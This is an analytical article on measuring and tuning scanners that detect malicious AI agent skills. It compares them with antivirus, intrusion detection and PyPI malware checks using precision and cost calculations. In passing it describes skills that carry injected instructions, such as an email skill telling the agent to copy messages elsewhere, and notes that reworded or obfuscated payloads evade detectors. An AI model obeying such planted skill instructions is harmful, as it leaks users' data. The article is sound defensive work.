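The bigger problem is that Snyk's team reviewed only flagged skills, so a malicious skill that set off no detector could not be among the 76 in the table. The 100% figures are therefore weak evidence of how many attacks the detectors catch.

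The 341 malicious skills that Koi found at about the same time suggest how large the error could be. The prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6% of the registry, or roughly 100 skills. If Snyk's copy contained all 341, the detector caught at most 30% of them, not 91%. It may still be a good detector, since many of those skills used fake installation steps instead of injected orders to the agent, but the table doesn't provide enough evidence to judge.

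The same bias affects Liu and colleagues' patterns, because the static stage had to flag a skill before anyone ran or read it. It also affects the ratio of 450 for the reverse-shell rule. Lusk marked another 401 skills as suspicious without confirming that they were malicious. If all of them were, the base rate would be ten times higher and the ratio would fall to about 43.

The rule's precision would still be 39%, because Lusk read all 23 matches. He averaged about 30 seconds per skill over the whole audit, so some verdicts may be wrong. Measuring the rule's recall would require malicious skills found another way, such as through user reports.

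### Tuning a rule set

All the rules in a scanner share one limit on false alarms. At a base rate of 0.16%, a scanner with 90% recall catches 144 malicious skills per 100,000, so it can raise at most 144 false alarms if at least half of its alerts are to be right. Thirty rules that never overlap could raise about five each. A rule that wrongly flags one honest skill in 1,000 looks excellent on its own, but it would use up about 100 of the 144.

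Tuning should start by running every rule on real skills from the registry and counting how many skills each rule matches. Counting findings instead would exaggerate the importance of rules that fire hundreds of times in one file. If a rule matches a few dozen skills, reviewers can read them all, and if it matches thousands, a random sample of 50 will usually show whether it is useless as a sign of malice.

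A rule also has to catch attacks that the others miss. Suppose one rule catches 40 attacks with 60 false alarms, and another catches 45 with 2,000. If the first rule already catches 38 of those 45, keeping the second adds seven attacks and nearly 2,000 false alarms. An operator looking for attackers would drop the second rule, unless those seven were of a kind that nothing else catches.

Some noisy rules have simple faults that are worth fixing first. Yang and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner flagged a skill for undeclared use of the command line, although the skill had declared it in a different form from the one the rule checked for. A SkillSpector rule for vulnerable software libraries often ignored version numbers, so it warned about flaws that did not apply.

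Demoting a rule is often better than deleting it, because a poor sign of malice can still be a good reason for review. Koc and colleagues compared SkillSpector's categories across ClawHub's clean and suspicious verdicts. SkillSpector flagged data exfiltration in 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones, a ratio of 1.4. Koc and colleagues describe the category as slightly more common among clean skills, but that compares raw counts (1,196 against 996), and there are far more clean skills. For dangerous code execution, the shares are 0.7% and 5.2%, a ratio of about 7. A review queue could keep dangerous code execution and give little weight to data exfiltration. Both ratios may be too high, since the model behind the verdicts had seen SkillSpector's findings.

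A rule's name is a poor guide to its value. The maintainers of *Scientific Agent Skills* blamed three rules for their systematic false positive, but not a fourth with "exfiltration" in its name, because one of that rule's findings had been genuine.

Many false alarms come from documentation, so a scanner can lower the severity of matches in quotations and code examples. Skipping those matches would be less safe, because an agent may run a command that SKILL.md presents as an example, and most of the harmful elements in Liu and colleagues' set were in that file. Test files can have a broader exemption if nothing in the skill tells the agent to open or run them. Reviewers should also read a sample of what the exemptions let through.

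Alert thresholds can be based on the scores of skills already in the registry. *SkillsMetric* set its cut-off well above the 95th percentile of real skills' scores, which kept the number of alerts manageable without relying on invented attacks. Cisco AI Defense supplies strict, balanced and permissive presets for its scanner, but an operator still has to measure how each one performs on local skills.

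Operators should then test the tuned rules on skills from sources they did not use for tuning. Yang and colleagues ran such a test after rewriting the instructions of a language-model detector to correct errors they had found. Average F1 improved in eight of nine settings. In the ninth, on a collection they had not used in their error analysis, one model made fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. Recall also falls when attackers adapt to the rules, so operators should repeat the test regularly with recent attacks.

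## What antivirus, intrusion detection and package registries learned about false alarms

Antivirus programs, like skill scanners, check collections in which nearly everything is harmless, yet people leave them running for years and seldom see a false alarm. The German testing institute AV-TEST ran 16 home products over 1,223,746 legitimate files for its *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026), and the average product wrongly flagged two, or about one in 600,000. A skill scanner with 90% recall needs a false alarm rate of one in 700 for half of its alerts to be right, and no rule-based skill scanner has been shown to achieve this.

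Intrusion detection systems and package registries have used similar patterns with much less success. Skills are more like packages than like ordinary Windows software, but some antivirus methods still work on them.

### How antivirus vendors keep false alarms down

The earliest antivirus products had few false alarms because each signature described one known virus, according to AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security*. The strictest kind of signature, a file hash, almost never matches a harmless file, but an attacker can evade it by changing one byte.

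Virus writers responded with polymorphic viruses, which alter part of their own code in each copy. Vendors then wrote generic signatures, which match only the code that all copies share. Later they added heuristics, which check for similarity to known malware, and behavioural detection, which monitors what a program does when it runs. These methods catch new malware, but they also flag legitimate programs, such as encryption tools, that act a little like malware.

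Vendors offset this with information about good files. They can test a new signature on a large collection of clean software before releasing it. They keep allowlists of known-good files, which the product leaves alone even if a signature matches. They also track prevalence, the number of customers' computers that hold a given file. A file that has been on a million computers for years without trouble is probably harmless. An unfamiliar file could be a new attack or a small firm's latest release, so products that block everything unfamiliar raise many false alarms.

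Three antivirus products that share the Avira engine suggest how much a product's settings and safeguards affect false alarms. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), F-Secure and TotalAV each missed two of 10,000 malware samples and raised 19 false alarms, while Fortect missed five and raised 10. *Details of False Alarms* (2026), an appendix to the test, attributes such gaps to differences in settings, allowlists, cloud services and quality checks.

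### What antivirus tests measure

The March 2026 test covered 20 products, which raised between 2 and 54 false alarms each, with an average of 14. These six show the range:

| Product | Malware stopped (of 10,000) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 9,998 | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 9,997 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 9,993 | 3 |
| Malwarebytes | 9,959 | 23 |
| Panda | 9,917 | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 9,909 | 8 |

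AV-Comparatives, which tests antivirus products, lowers a product's award if it raises more than ten false alarms. F-Secure and TotalAV stopped the most malware but missed the top award for this reason. Panda had by far the most false alarms and the second-worst protection, so more false alarms don't necessarily mean better protection. Hardly any published test of a skill scanner penalises false alarms as directly as AV-Comparatives does.

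AV-Comparatives doesn't give the number of clean files in either document, so readers can't turn these counts into false-positive rates. The counts only show which products raised more false alarms on the same files.

The VB100 certification scheme sets limits on error rates. One version of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology*, since replaced, used about 100,000 clean files from a collection of more than 400,000. A product could flag at most 0.01% of them, or ten files, and miss at most 0.5% of the malware. A scanner exactly at those limits would have a likelihood ratio of 9,950, which gives a precision of 94% in a registry where 0.16% of skills are malicious. A later version fails a product that flags more than 0.05% of clean files or catches less than 75% of malware. A product exactly at both of these limits would have a likelihood ratio of 1,500, well above the 625 that a skill scanner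 needs for 50% precision in the same registry.

But the antivirus tests are easier than scanning skills because they don't count alarms on some borderline software. AV-TEST removes "gray areas" software, such as remote administration programs, password recovery programs and commercial keyloggers, from its clean files, according to its *Test Modules under Windows*. AV-Comparatives doesn't count alarms on cracks, key generators and other highly questionable tools. Similar skills, such as credential managers and penetration-testing tools, cause many of the false alarms that researchers have traced. An antivirus product's false alarm rate might be much higher than one in 600,000 if the tests counted borderline software.

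Many of the clean files are also familiar to the vendors. Virus Bulletin collects its files from popular downloads. AMTSO, the industry's testing-standards body, warns in its *Guidelines to False Positive Testing* (2016) that vendors quickly allowlist widespread clean files, so it recommends fresh ones. AV-Comparatives says most false alarms involve files with fewer than a hundred current users, because vendors have usually allowlisted the most popular files or fix errors on them very fast. A test on familiar files partly measures the allowlist, which is reasonable for a product that ships with one, but the result is weak evidence of how the same signatures would perform on newly written files.

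A count of false alarms also treats a wrongly flagged game and a wrongly flagged part of Windows as equally bad. AMTSO suggests weighing each error by how critical the file is, how many people use it and how easily they can get it back. AV-Comparatives applies a version of this idea in its *Business Security Test March-April 2026 Factsheet* (2026), which requires zero false alarms on common business software before a business product is certified but sets looser limits for other files.

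### Two updates that disabled Windows

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released definition file 5958, which had a signature for the virus W32/Wecorl.a. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the signature also matched svchost.exe, a valid system file, as US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) warned the same day. McAfee's software quarantined the file, and Microsoft (2010) told customers that this would make the machine restart repeatedly and possibly crash.

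DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that McAfee's central management tool, which companies used to update all their computers, appeared to have spread the bad file faster. The tool could not undo the damage because affected machines lost their network connection. McAfee issued a corrected definition file and a repair program that restored svchost.exe, according to its support article, reproduced in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*.

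McAfee says in eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* that the signature had passed its quality testing. A technician's blog, 404TechSupport, relays a plausible but second-hand explanation from McAfee's chief executive and a visiting engineer. They reportedly said that an employee had changed the test environment to match a defence customer's and nobody had changed it back, so the test didn't reveal the fault on Service Pack 3.

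Symantec had made a similar mistake three years earlier. Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007) describes an update of 17 May 2007 that misidentified two Windows files, netapi32.dll and lsasrv.dll, as a backdoor called Haxdoor. According to TechSpot's *Symantec breaks Chinese versions of Windows XP*, the update affected only computers running the Simplified Chinese version of Windows XP Service Pack 2 with a particular Microsoft patch.

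TechCentral.ie's *Bad Norton update zaps ‘millions’ of PCs* (2007) cites China's official news agency for an estimate of millions of affected PCs, and other reports for thousands or tens of thousands. Virus Bulletin's *Symantec sued for false positive* (2007) also gives tens of thousands, and reports that a Chinese lawyer sued Symantec for about $213. Symantec soon sent out a corrected update, but it helped only people who had not yet restarted their computers, according to iTnews' *Bad Norton update zaps millions of PCs*.

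McAfee's signature wrongly flagged one file as malware, and Symantec's flagged two. In a test on a million clean files, either signature would have had a very low false-positive rate. They caused damage because the files were important and both companies sent the faulty updates to many customers before anyone noticed the error.

Staged updates reduce this risk. The vendor sends new signatures to a small share of computers, waits for complaints or crashes, and then releases them to everyone else. Staging would have caught the Symantec error only if the first group had included Chinese-language machines with the right patch and the company had waited long enough for people to restart them. A registry can get much of the same protection by running a new rule over every skill it already holds and reading the matches before anyone else sees them.

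### How security analysts deal with alarms

An intrusion detection system can't rely on a list of known-good files, because network traffic differs between organisations and changes from day to day. People sort most of the alarms. In larger organisations, they work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 people from seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Nearly half received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some at large organisations received more than 100,000, with fewer than 20 analysts to deal with them. Participants' estimates of how many alerts were genuine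 varied widely, from one in 100 to 50 in 200.

The 99% in the title comes from a single lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Alahmadi and colleagues argue that most of these alarms are better described as benign triggers, which are correct matches on activity that the organisation considers legitimate. For example, one analyst's rules correctly identified outdated versions of Java, but many of the monitored firms used old versions, so the rules raised a large number of alarms. A false alarm, in the stricter sense, has no security-related event behind it. One rule looked for "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database, and fired each time a shop sold what was apparently a folding table.

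River-levels has both kinds of match. The rule for instruction override wrongly matches a sentence about duplicate gauge readings, a mistake like the alarm about the folding table. A better pattern would fix it. The rule for remote script execution correctly matches a command that downloads and runs an installer, so a better pattern would not remove that alert. To clear it, somebody has to know the gauge company and decide whether to trust it.

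A company's analysts can learn which old programs the company has chosen to keep, and record exceptions for them. A registry doesn't know who will install river-levels or whether they use the gauge company's service. A company scanning skills for its own staff can therefore dismiss false alarms more easily than the registry can.

Nobody counted the alarms of each type in the study, so the claim that most are benign triggers rests on what the analysts said. The seven centres were a convenience sample, five of them in Britain. Still, the distinction between benign triggers and false positives may explain a disagreement between studies. Alahmadi and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who think of benign triggers as noise, not false positives, could give that answer even if they had more alarms than they could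 handle.

Too many alarms can lead people to ignore a true one. In 2013, a new malware detector at the US retailer Target raised an alarm before thieves took customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's security staff had also turned off the detector's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that distrust of a noisy tool may have contributed, though the case doesn't prove it.

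Yang (2024) studied the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where the network monitor Zeek produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. That is about 63,000 a day, too many for any team to read one by one. The centre had 227 reports of true attacks between 2002 and 2022. Even if all of those attacks had happened in the last five years of that period, there would have been about half a million alerts per attack. This ratio doesn't measure precision, because one attack can cause thousands of alerts.

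Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre judged whether alarms from their own workplace pointed to real security problems. 83% of their decisions were correct, but they could rarely give a correct justification.

If reviewers were right about 83% of malicious skills and 83% of benign ones, they would condemn 120 of the 144 malicious skills flagged in the earlier example and about 850 of the 4,992 benign ones, for a precision of 12%. Reviewers with more time might do better, and the study is too small to give a reliable error rate. But a low base rate reduces the precision of quick human judgements just as it does a scanner's, so a registry should ask reviewers for written evidence before it removes a skill.

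*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) examines why machine learning had succeeded in other fields but rarely in working intrusion detection systems. One reason is that errors do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false intrusion alarm takes up an expensive analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. A detector therefore needs to be far more accurate than a recommender. The paper is about systems that learn what normal traffic looks like, but its point about errors applies equally to fixed rules, and Axelsson had already calculated how few false alarms an operator could tolerate.

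### Why the Python Package Index switched off its scanner

The closest precedent for a skill registry is the Python Package Index, or PyPI, from which programmers install Python software. Anyone can publish there, and a handful of volunteers run it. In February 2020 PyPI added automated malware checks based on YARA rules, but two years later its administrators had disabled them.

To investigate what went wrong, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) tested PyPI's checks and two other rule-based scanners on 168 malicious packages, 986 randomly chosen ones and 1,430 popular ones in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, later published as *Bad Snakes*. They ran each scanner first on setup.py, which can run code when someone installs a package, and then on all Python files. They counted a package as flagged if it set off at least one alert.

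| Scanner and files checked | Malicious flagged | Random packages flagged | Popular packages flagged | Likelihood ratio (malicious to random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI checks, setup.py | 58.9% | 14.9% | 33.2% | 3.95 |
| PyPI checks, all files | 85.7% | 67.8% | 94.2% | 1.26 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, setup.py | 50.6% | 33.1% | 41.7% | 1.53 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, all files | 85.1% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 1.10 |
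| Bandit4Mal, setup.py | 66.7% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 0.95 |
| Bandit4Mal, all files | 90.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% | 1.07 |

When run on all files, every scanner flagged a larger share of popular packages than of malicious ones, probably because popular packages contain far more code. OSS-Detect-Backdoor's ratio of 1.10 is close to the 1.15 that Truong-Le and colleagues' results imply for skills, so the tool did not perform poorly on skills only because it was built for packages.

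Raising the number of alerts needed to flag a package didn't solve the false alarm problem for any of the scanners. A threshold of three gave the best balance, and above four the scanners missed many of the malicious packages. No malicious package set off more than three of PyPI's alerts in setup.py, but one benign package set off 45. When scanning all files, OSS-Detect-Backdoor raised 124,267 alerts on a single popular package.

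The location of alerts mattered more than their number. PyPI's checks had a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 in setup.py but only 1.26 across all files, since few benign packages need to do much during installation. Alerts about network access in setup.py were the most promising sign of a malicious package. Rules that detect code starting other programs fired about equally often on malicious and benign packages. SKILL.md is not a comparable place to look, because people writing benign and malicious skills both put their commands there. A rule might do better in places where commands are unusual, such as a skill's short description, though nobody appears to have tested this.

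Vu and colleagues also interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and one academic. Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 new releases, and administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. At a minute each, reviewing the malicious packages alone would take all of that time. A scanner that flagged 14.9% of harmless releases would add about 3,000 false alarms a week, which would take another 50 hours to review at the same rate.

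This explains why the administrators asked for a false-positive rate of effectively zero. Vu and colleagues put the limit at 0.001% for a check that runs after publication, and lower for one that blocks publication. At 0.001%, PyPI would get one false alarm about every five weeks. Three interviews are weak evidence for such an exact number. It would also be hard to prove that a scanner meets the limit, because it would have to check about 300,000 benign packages without a false alarm, and PyPI had almost 400,000 projects in total.

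The administrators worried much less about missed attacks. They didn't believe any automated system could stop a skilled attacker, and many malicious packages had almost no real downloads. They wanted to clear out the steady flow of crude attacks with little effort. A scanner with low recall would have suited them if its alerts were nearly always right.

PyPI came to rely on outside researchers, who run their own scanners, sort through the false alarms and report what they find. Security companies get publicity in return. A researcher may tolerate a 15% false-positive rate for a while, because a single discovery can justify reviewing many false alarms.

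*MalGuard* (2025) describes this arrangement with a newer, machine-learning detector. Its developers scanned 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over 39 days and got 144 alerts. Two of them reviewed every flagged package, and a security expert did a second review. They confirmed 113 packages as malicious, and PyPI removed 109 of those. The other 31 alerts were for test demos and pranks, including a package that displays the words "Crazy Thursday".

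The confirmed packages make up 0.18% of the total, almost the same base rate as Liu and colleagues found for skills, yet 78% of the alerts were right. The false-positive rate was 0.05%, about 50 times the administrators' limit. Even so, the detector raised only about 26 alerts a week, which at a minute each is close to the 20 minutes an administrator would spend. High precision at a base rate this low is therefore possible for code, though not necessarily with fixed rules. (The developers reviewed only flagged packages, so the scan doesn't show how many attacks the detector missed.)

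### What carries over to skills

Exact signatures also work on agent instructions when a campaign uploads the same file many times, as happened on ClawHub. Generic signatures work too, as long as the copies share something the attacker can't easily change, such as a server address or a distinctive block of code.

Generic signatures work less well on prose. A polymorphic virus has to keep some working code, which gives a signature something to match. An instruction to an agent can be completely reworded and still have the same effect, which is how Munirathinam's attacks escaped detection. A generic signature for a skill should therefore target the address it contacts or the command it runs, not the surrounding sentences. It would still miss an email skill that simply asks the agent to copy messages to a new address.

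Allowlists depend on the same good files turning up repeatedly, as Windows system files do. Skills recur much less often. In Xiong and Zhang's June 2026 data, the most downloaded tenth of ClawHub skills received 47% of all downloads. Reviewing those roughly 6,500 skills at ten minutes each would take about 1,100 hours, more than half a working year for one person. The other 53% of downloads were spread across nearly 59,000 skills.

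If popular skills set off false alarms as often as others, exempting the most popular tenth would remove about a tenth of the false alarms from a registry's review queue. It could remove nearly half for a company that scans skills at installation, assuming that its staff choose skills much as ClawHub's users do. The reduction could be larger if popular skills, like popular Python packages, are longer and set off more false alarms. But attackers can inflate download counts, so reviewers should use popularity to decide which skills to read first rather than to exempt any.

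An allowlist of hashes quickly goes out of date because any edit to a skill changes its hash. In Koc and colleagues' snapshot, ClawHub had almost three times as many public artefacts as current skills, which suggests that many skills have gone through several versions. Each new version needs another review, although the reviewer can usually read just the changed lines. The same sensitivity to edits is useful against near copies such as the altered presentation skill, whose three added lines would give it a different hash from the original.

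Official skills are the easiest case. A company can approve a fixed version of a skill from a software maker it already trusts, record a hash of the whole folder and stop scanning the skill until the hash changes. Exempting everything the maker publishes would be riskier, because someone who took over the maker's account could publish anything. The hash covers only the files in the folder, not the installer that river-levels downloads.

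Registries can build clean collections too. ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June were about a nineteenth of AV-TEST's collection, but that is plenty for testing a single rule. A rule that matched none of them would have a false-positive rate below about 0.005% on similar skills. Some of the listings are attacks, but a rule for detecting attackers should match so few skills that reviewers can read every match. They should keep the false matches and test every later version of the rule on them with the same settings as in production, since McAfee's error occurred when the settings differed.

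False alarms are harder to discover in a skill registry than in antivirus software. Antivirus vendors collect data from customers' machines and usually hear quickly when they block something popular. Most ClawHub skills have no stars or comments, and an author whose skill drops out of the search results may never learn why. To get feedback, a registry would have to tell authors which line set off an alert and give them a way to object.

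Shared verdicts can also spread mistakes. AV-Comparatives reports that vendors copy one another's detections, and that some defend a false alarm by noting that other products flag the same file. If skill registries exchange blocklists, they should exchange the evidence too. Antivirus verdicts are of limited use for skills, since only about 3% of VirusTotal's flags on ClawHub coincided with a malicious verdict.

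Skills already have a division of labour like PyPI's, since Koi, Snyk and academic teams have found and reported many malicious ones. Their help is valuable even if their scanners are noisy, as long as they read the alerts before passing them on. A registry that ran a noisy scanner itself would have to read the alerts itself. ClawHub gained about 2,400 listings a week between March and June. If its static rules flagged new skills at the 6.6% rate that Koc and colleagues found across the registry, they would have produced about 160 alerts a week. A volunteer with PyPI's 20 minutes could read 20 of them at one minute each.

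## Deciding whether an alert should block, queue or warn

A false alarm that takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time does less harm than one that removes an honest author's skill from a registry. A scanner too unreliable to block skills may therefore still be good enough to queue them for review. The 50% precision used as a yardstick in earlier calculations is the right target only when a false alarm does as much harm as a correct alert prevents.

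### The precision an action needs

Let C be the cost of acting on a benign skill, and L the loss avoided by acting on a malicious one, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. If a share q of alerts is correct, acting on an alert saves qL on average and wastes (1 − q)C. Acting is worthwhile when the saving is larger:

```
qL > (1 − q)C
q  > C/(C + L)
```

The required precision depends only on the ratio of L to C. The table shows this precision for three ratios, and how good a scanner must be to reach it at a base rate of 0.16%.

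| L/C | Precision needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest false-positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 63 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.3 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.6 | No limit |

In the last row, the required precision is below the base rate, so acting on every skill would be better than acting on none. A company about to install a skill on its payroll computer may be in that position. Somebody should read the skill whether or not a scanner has flagged it.

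In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), Ulvila and Gaffney apply the same reasoning to intrusion alarms. Their main example treats missing an intrusion as 500 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, so responding is worthwhile if an alarm has at least a 0.2% chance of being right. They take the base rate from the DARPA evaluation, which had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions. For one detector, the best of five settings was the most sensitive, which caught 72% of intrusion attempts and raised 15 false alarms per 100,000 sessions. By Bayes' rule, only about 24% of its alarms would be right, but that is still far above the 0.2% needed to justify responding.

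The costs are hard to estimate. Ulvila and Gaffney recommend using an organisation's own records rather than industry surveys, and counting disruption to users as well as the responder's time. The formula also holds only if somebody acts properly on every alert. If reviewers stop paying attention because 99 alerts in 100 are false, L falls and the required precision rises.

### Sizing a review queue

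A registry also needs enough people to read the alerts. Xiong and Zhang found that 26,229 of the listings visible on ClawHub in June 2026 were created in March, the busiest month. ClawHub's static rules flag 6.57% of skills, and at that rate the March listings would need about 1,720 reviews. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 287 hours, or nearly a month of full-time work for two people.

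If 0.3% of the listings are malicious and the rules flag 12.6% of those, as in Koc and colleagues' data, the reviewers would find about ten malicious skills, one for every 29 hours of work. The rules would miss another 69. At an assumed $60 an hour, the queue pays for itself only if finding a malicious skill prevents at least $1,700 of harm.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Reviews | Hours | Malicious skills found | Hours per malicious skill |
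|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,720 | 287 | 10 | 29 |
| Two minutes per review | 1,720 | 57 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Base rate of 0.16% | 1,720 | 287 | 5 | 54 |
| Base rate of 12%, as in Koi's audit | 1,910 | 318 | 397 | 0.8 |
| Perfect recall | 1,790 | 299 | 79 | 3.8 |
| False-positive rate of 0.5% | 140 | 23 | 10 | 2.4 |

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every malicious skill they open, which is unlikely in two minutes. It also leaves out listings that disappeared before June and new versions of existing skills, so the real workload in March would have been larger.

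The same queue is much more useful if its purpose is to find skills that deserve review. About 69% of static flags on ClawHub were on skills with a suspicious or malicious verdict. At that rate, the reviewers would find about 1,200 such skills, or one every 14 minutes. Whether this justifies 287 hours of review depends on what the registry does with skills that are carelessly written but not malicious. L is close to zero if the registry only adds a note that nobody reads.

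Workload also varies by month. Between 22 June and 14 July, ClawHub grew by about 930 listings a week, which would produce about 60 static alerts and ten hours of reviewing. In March, there would have been about 390 alerts and 65 hours of reviewing a week. A team sized for July would have left about five out of six March alerts unread.

Xiong and Zhang recommend using pattern matches to prioritise reviews rather than to block skills automatically, once somebody has measured the patterns' precision and recall. Reviewers who can't read everything could start with the most popular skills and with matches from the rules that are most often right. But an attacker could exploit a fixed order by flooding the top of the queue with harmless skills that match those rules, so reviewers should also pick some cases at random.

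### Screening in stages

A registry can shorten the queue by first running a scanner that takes little compute, then a more demanding check on whatever it flags. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) tests a three-stage detector. The first stage combines about 60 patterns with checks of code structure and metadata. A language model then answers four separate questions about each flagged skill, such as whether its instructions match its stated purpose. Finally, three other models vote on the skills that still look risky.

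On 55 malicious and 335 benign skills, the first stage flagged all 55 malicious skills and 106 benign ones. The second stage kept all 55 and 28 of the 106, and the vote kept 52 and 5. Each stage has a likelihood ratio for the skills that reached it, and these multiply:

```
stage 1:  (55/55) / (106/335) = 3.16
stage 2:  (55/55) / (28/106)  = 3.79
stage 3:  (52/55) / (5/28)    = 5.29
together: 3.16 × 3.79 × 5.29  = 63
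```

This always works if testers measure each stage on the skills that passed the one before. If they measure each stage separately on all skills, it works only if the stages' errors are independent given the true class, as with two matching rules.

Real checks often fail this condition because the same line causes errors in both. For example, the installation command in river-levels could match a pattern, and a language model could also flag it.

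*SkillGate* offers a rough test of whether pattern matching and a language model make independent errors. Its patterns alone caught 90% of malicious skills and flagged 27.1% of benign ones. A language model reading every file in full caught 80.4% and flagged 1.76%. If their errors were independent, requiring both to flag a skill would have given 72.4% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.48%, for a likelihood ratio of 152. The actual two-stage detector had 76.9% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.13%, more than twice the predicted rate, for a likelihood ratio of 68. The comparison isn't exact, because the model in the two-stage detector sees only the text around each match.

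Truong-Le and colleagues combine three kinds of evidence. Their pipeline matches static rules, has an agent try out the skill in a sandbox while refusing dangerous steps, and gives the results to language models that decide on a verdict. It detected 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign ones. In the test, 93% of its alerts were correct. At a base rate of 0.16%, only about 1.6% would be:

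| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Yang, first stage | 100% | 31.6% | 3.2 | 0.5% |
| Hou and Yang, two stages | 100% | 8.4% | 12 | 1.9% |
| Hou and Yang, all three stages | 94.5% | 1.5% | 63 | 9.2% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' pipeline | 85% | 8.3% | 10 | 1.6% |
| *SkillGate*, both stages | 76.9% | 1.13% | 68 | 9.8% |

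These precisions are uncertain because they are based on few false alarms. The pipeline's five false alarms in 60 are compatible with a false-positive rate between about 3% and 18%, which puts its precision between 0.7% and 5%. *SkillGate* averages three runs that produced 7, 24 and 20 false alarms on the same 1,500 files. If recall stayed at the average, precision would range from 7% to 21% across those runs.

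All the complete detectors in the table are good enough for an action with an L/C ratio of 100. At a ratio of 10, only the two best qualify, and barely. Ulvila and Gaffney compare detectors by expected cost, which adds the cost of false alarms to the cost of missed attacks:

```
cost per skill = (1 − p)fC + p(1 − r)L
```

The next table gives this cost per 1,000 skills, in multiples of C, at a base rate of 0.16%.

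| Policy | L/C = 10 | L/C = 100 | L/C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Act on every skill | 998 | 998 | 998 |
| Act on ClawHub's static flags | 79 | 205 | 1,464 |
| Act on the Truong-Le pipeline's flags | 86 | 107 | 323 |
| Act on *SkillGate*'s flags | 15 | 48 | 381 |

No detector is best for every purpose. If a missed attack is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, acting on ClawHub's static flags does more harm than ignoring them. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, the Truong-Le pipeline does better than *SkillGate* despite raising many false alarms, because it misses fewer attacks.

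Acting when either of two checks raises an alert can be better than requiring both to agree. In Ulvila and Gaffney's example, with two independent detectors and the DARPA base rate, the best policy was to respond if either raised an alarm. This cut the expected cost by more than two thirds compared with using one detector. Requiring both alarms was better only when intrusions were much rarer.

### Attacks the first stage discards

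If the first stage passes a malicious skill as safe, no later stage checks it. By default, *SkillGate* accepts any file that matches no pattern. It missed 15 of its 150 malicious files this way, and the language model wrongly cleared about 20 more. Payloads encoded with modular arithmetic or invisible characters were among the remaining problems. Attacks in ordinary English, such as the one in the email skill, may be even harder to detect.

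ClawHub's static rules would be a very poor first-stage filter. They flag only 12.6% of malicious skills, so even a perfect second stage could find only those.

Hou and Yang set their first threshold low, at 0.3, because the lowest-scoring malicious skill in their benchmark scored 0.35. But they chose the threshold on the same 55 malicious skills that they used to measure recall, so their 100% recall is probably too optimistic. Even a perfect score on 55 new malicious skills would be compatible with missing about one attack in 20.

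A small trained model may be a better first filter than rules. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained one to score SKILL.md files and set its threshold to catch 99% of malicious skills. At that recall, it flagged 22.6% of benign skills when tested on attack types absent from the training data, and 50.5% when tested on skills from unfamiliar sources. Both rates are far too high for blocking, but a first stage that removes half of the harmless skills leaves only about half as many to check.

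Huang and colleagues point out that the second stage limits recall too, because a precise language-model judge that filters their model's flags will also miss some malicious skills. GPT-5.5 caught only about 43% of the malicious skills from unfamiliar sources, so a detector that required its agreement could catch no more than that.

Rules can also help without deciding by themselves whether to block a skill. Given sandbox results, Truong-Le and colleagues' language models detected 63 malicious skills and raised five false alarms. Adding the static findings increased detections to 68 with no extra false alarms. Without sandbox results, however, adding the static findings cut detections from 54 to 28 and false alarms from 21 to 3. In that case, the rules seem to have made the models too reluctant to call a skill malicious.

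### What to do with a flagged skill

Blocking needs the highest precision, because a false alarm deprives users of a skill and may damage its author's reputation. *SkillGate* blocks skills that its model classifies as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7, quarantines more doubtful ones for human review, and shows a warning for the weakest cases. Only about three of its 17 false alarms were severe enough to block a skill. The paper doesn't report recall for blocks alone, but even if every correct detection led to a block, only about 38% of blocks would be correct at a base rate of 0.16%.

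ClawHub doesn't block skills on static findings alone. Its documentation describes these findings as internal context for the broader review. Anthropic blocks skills and plugins uploaded to Claude if they fail its scan. If the scan gives a warning instead, the user can still use the skill after acknowledging it. Uploaders can't override a block unless they have the right role in their organisation. This is sensible, since an attacker may have persuaded the uploader that the skill is safe.

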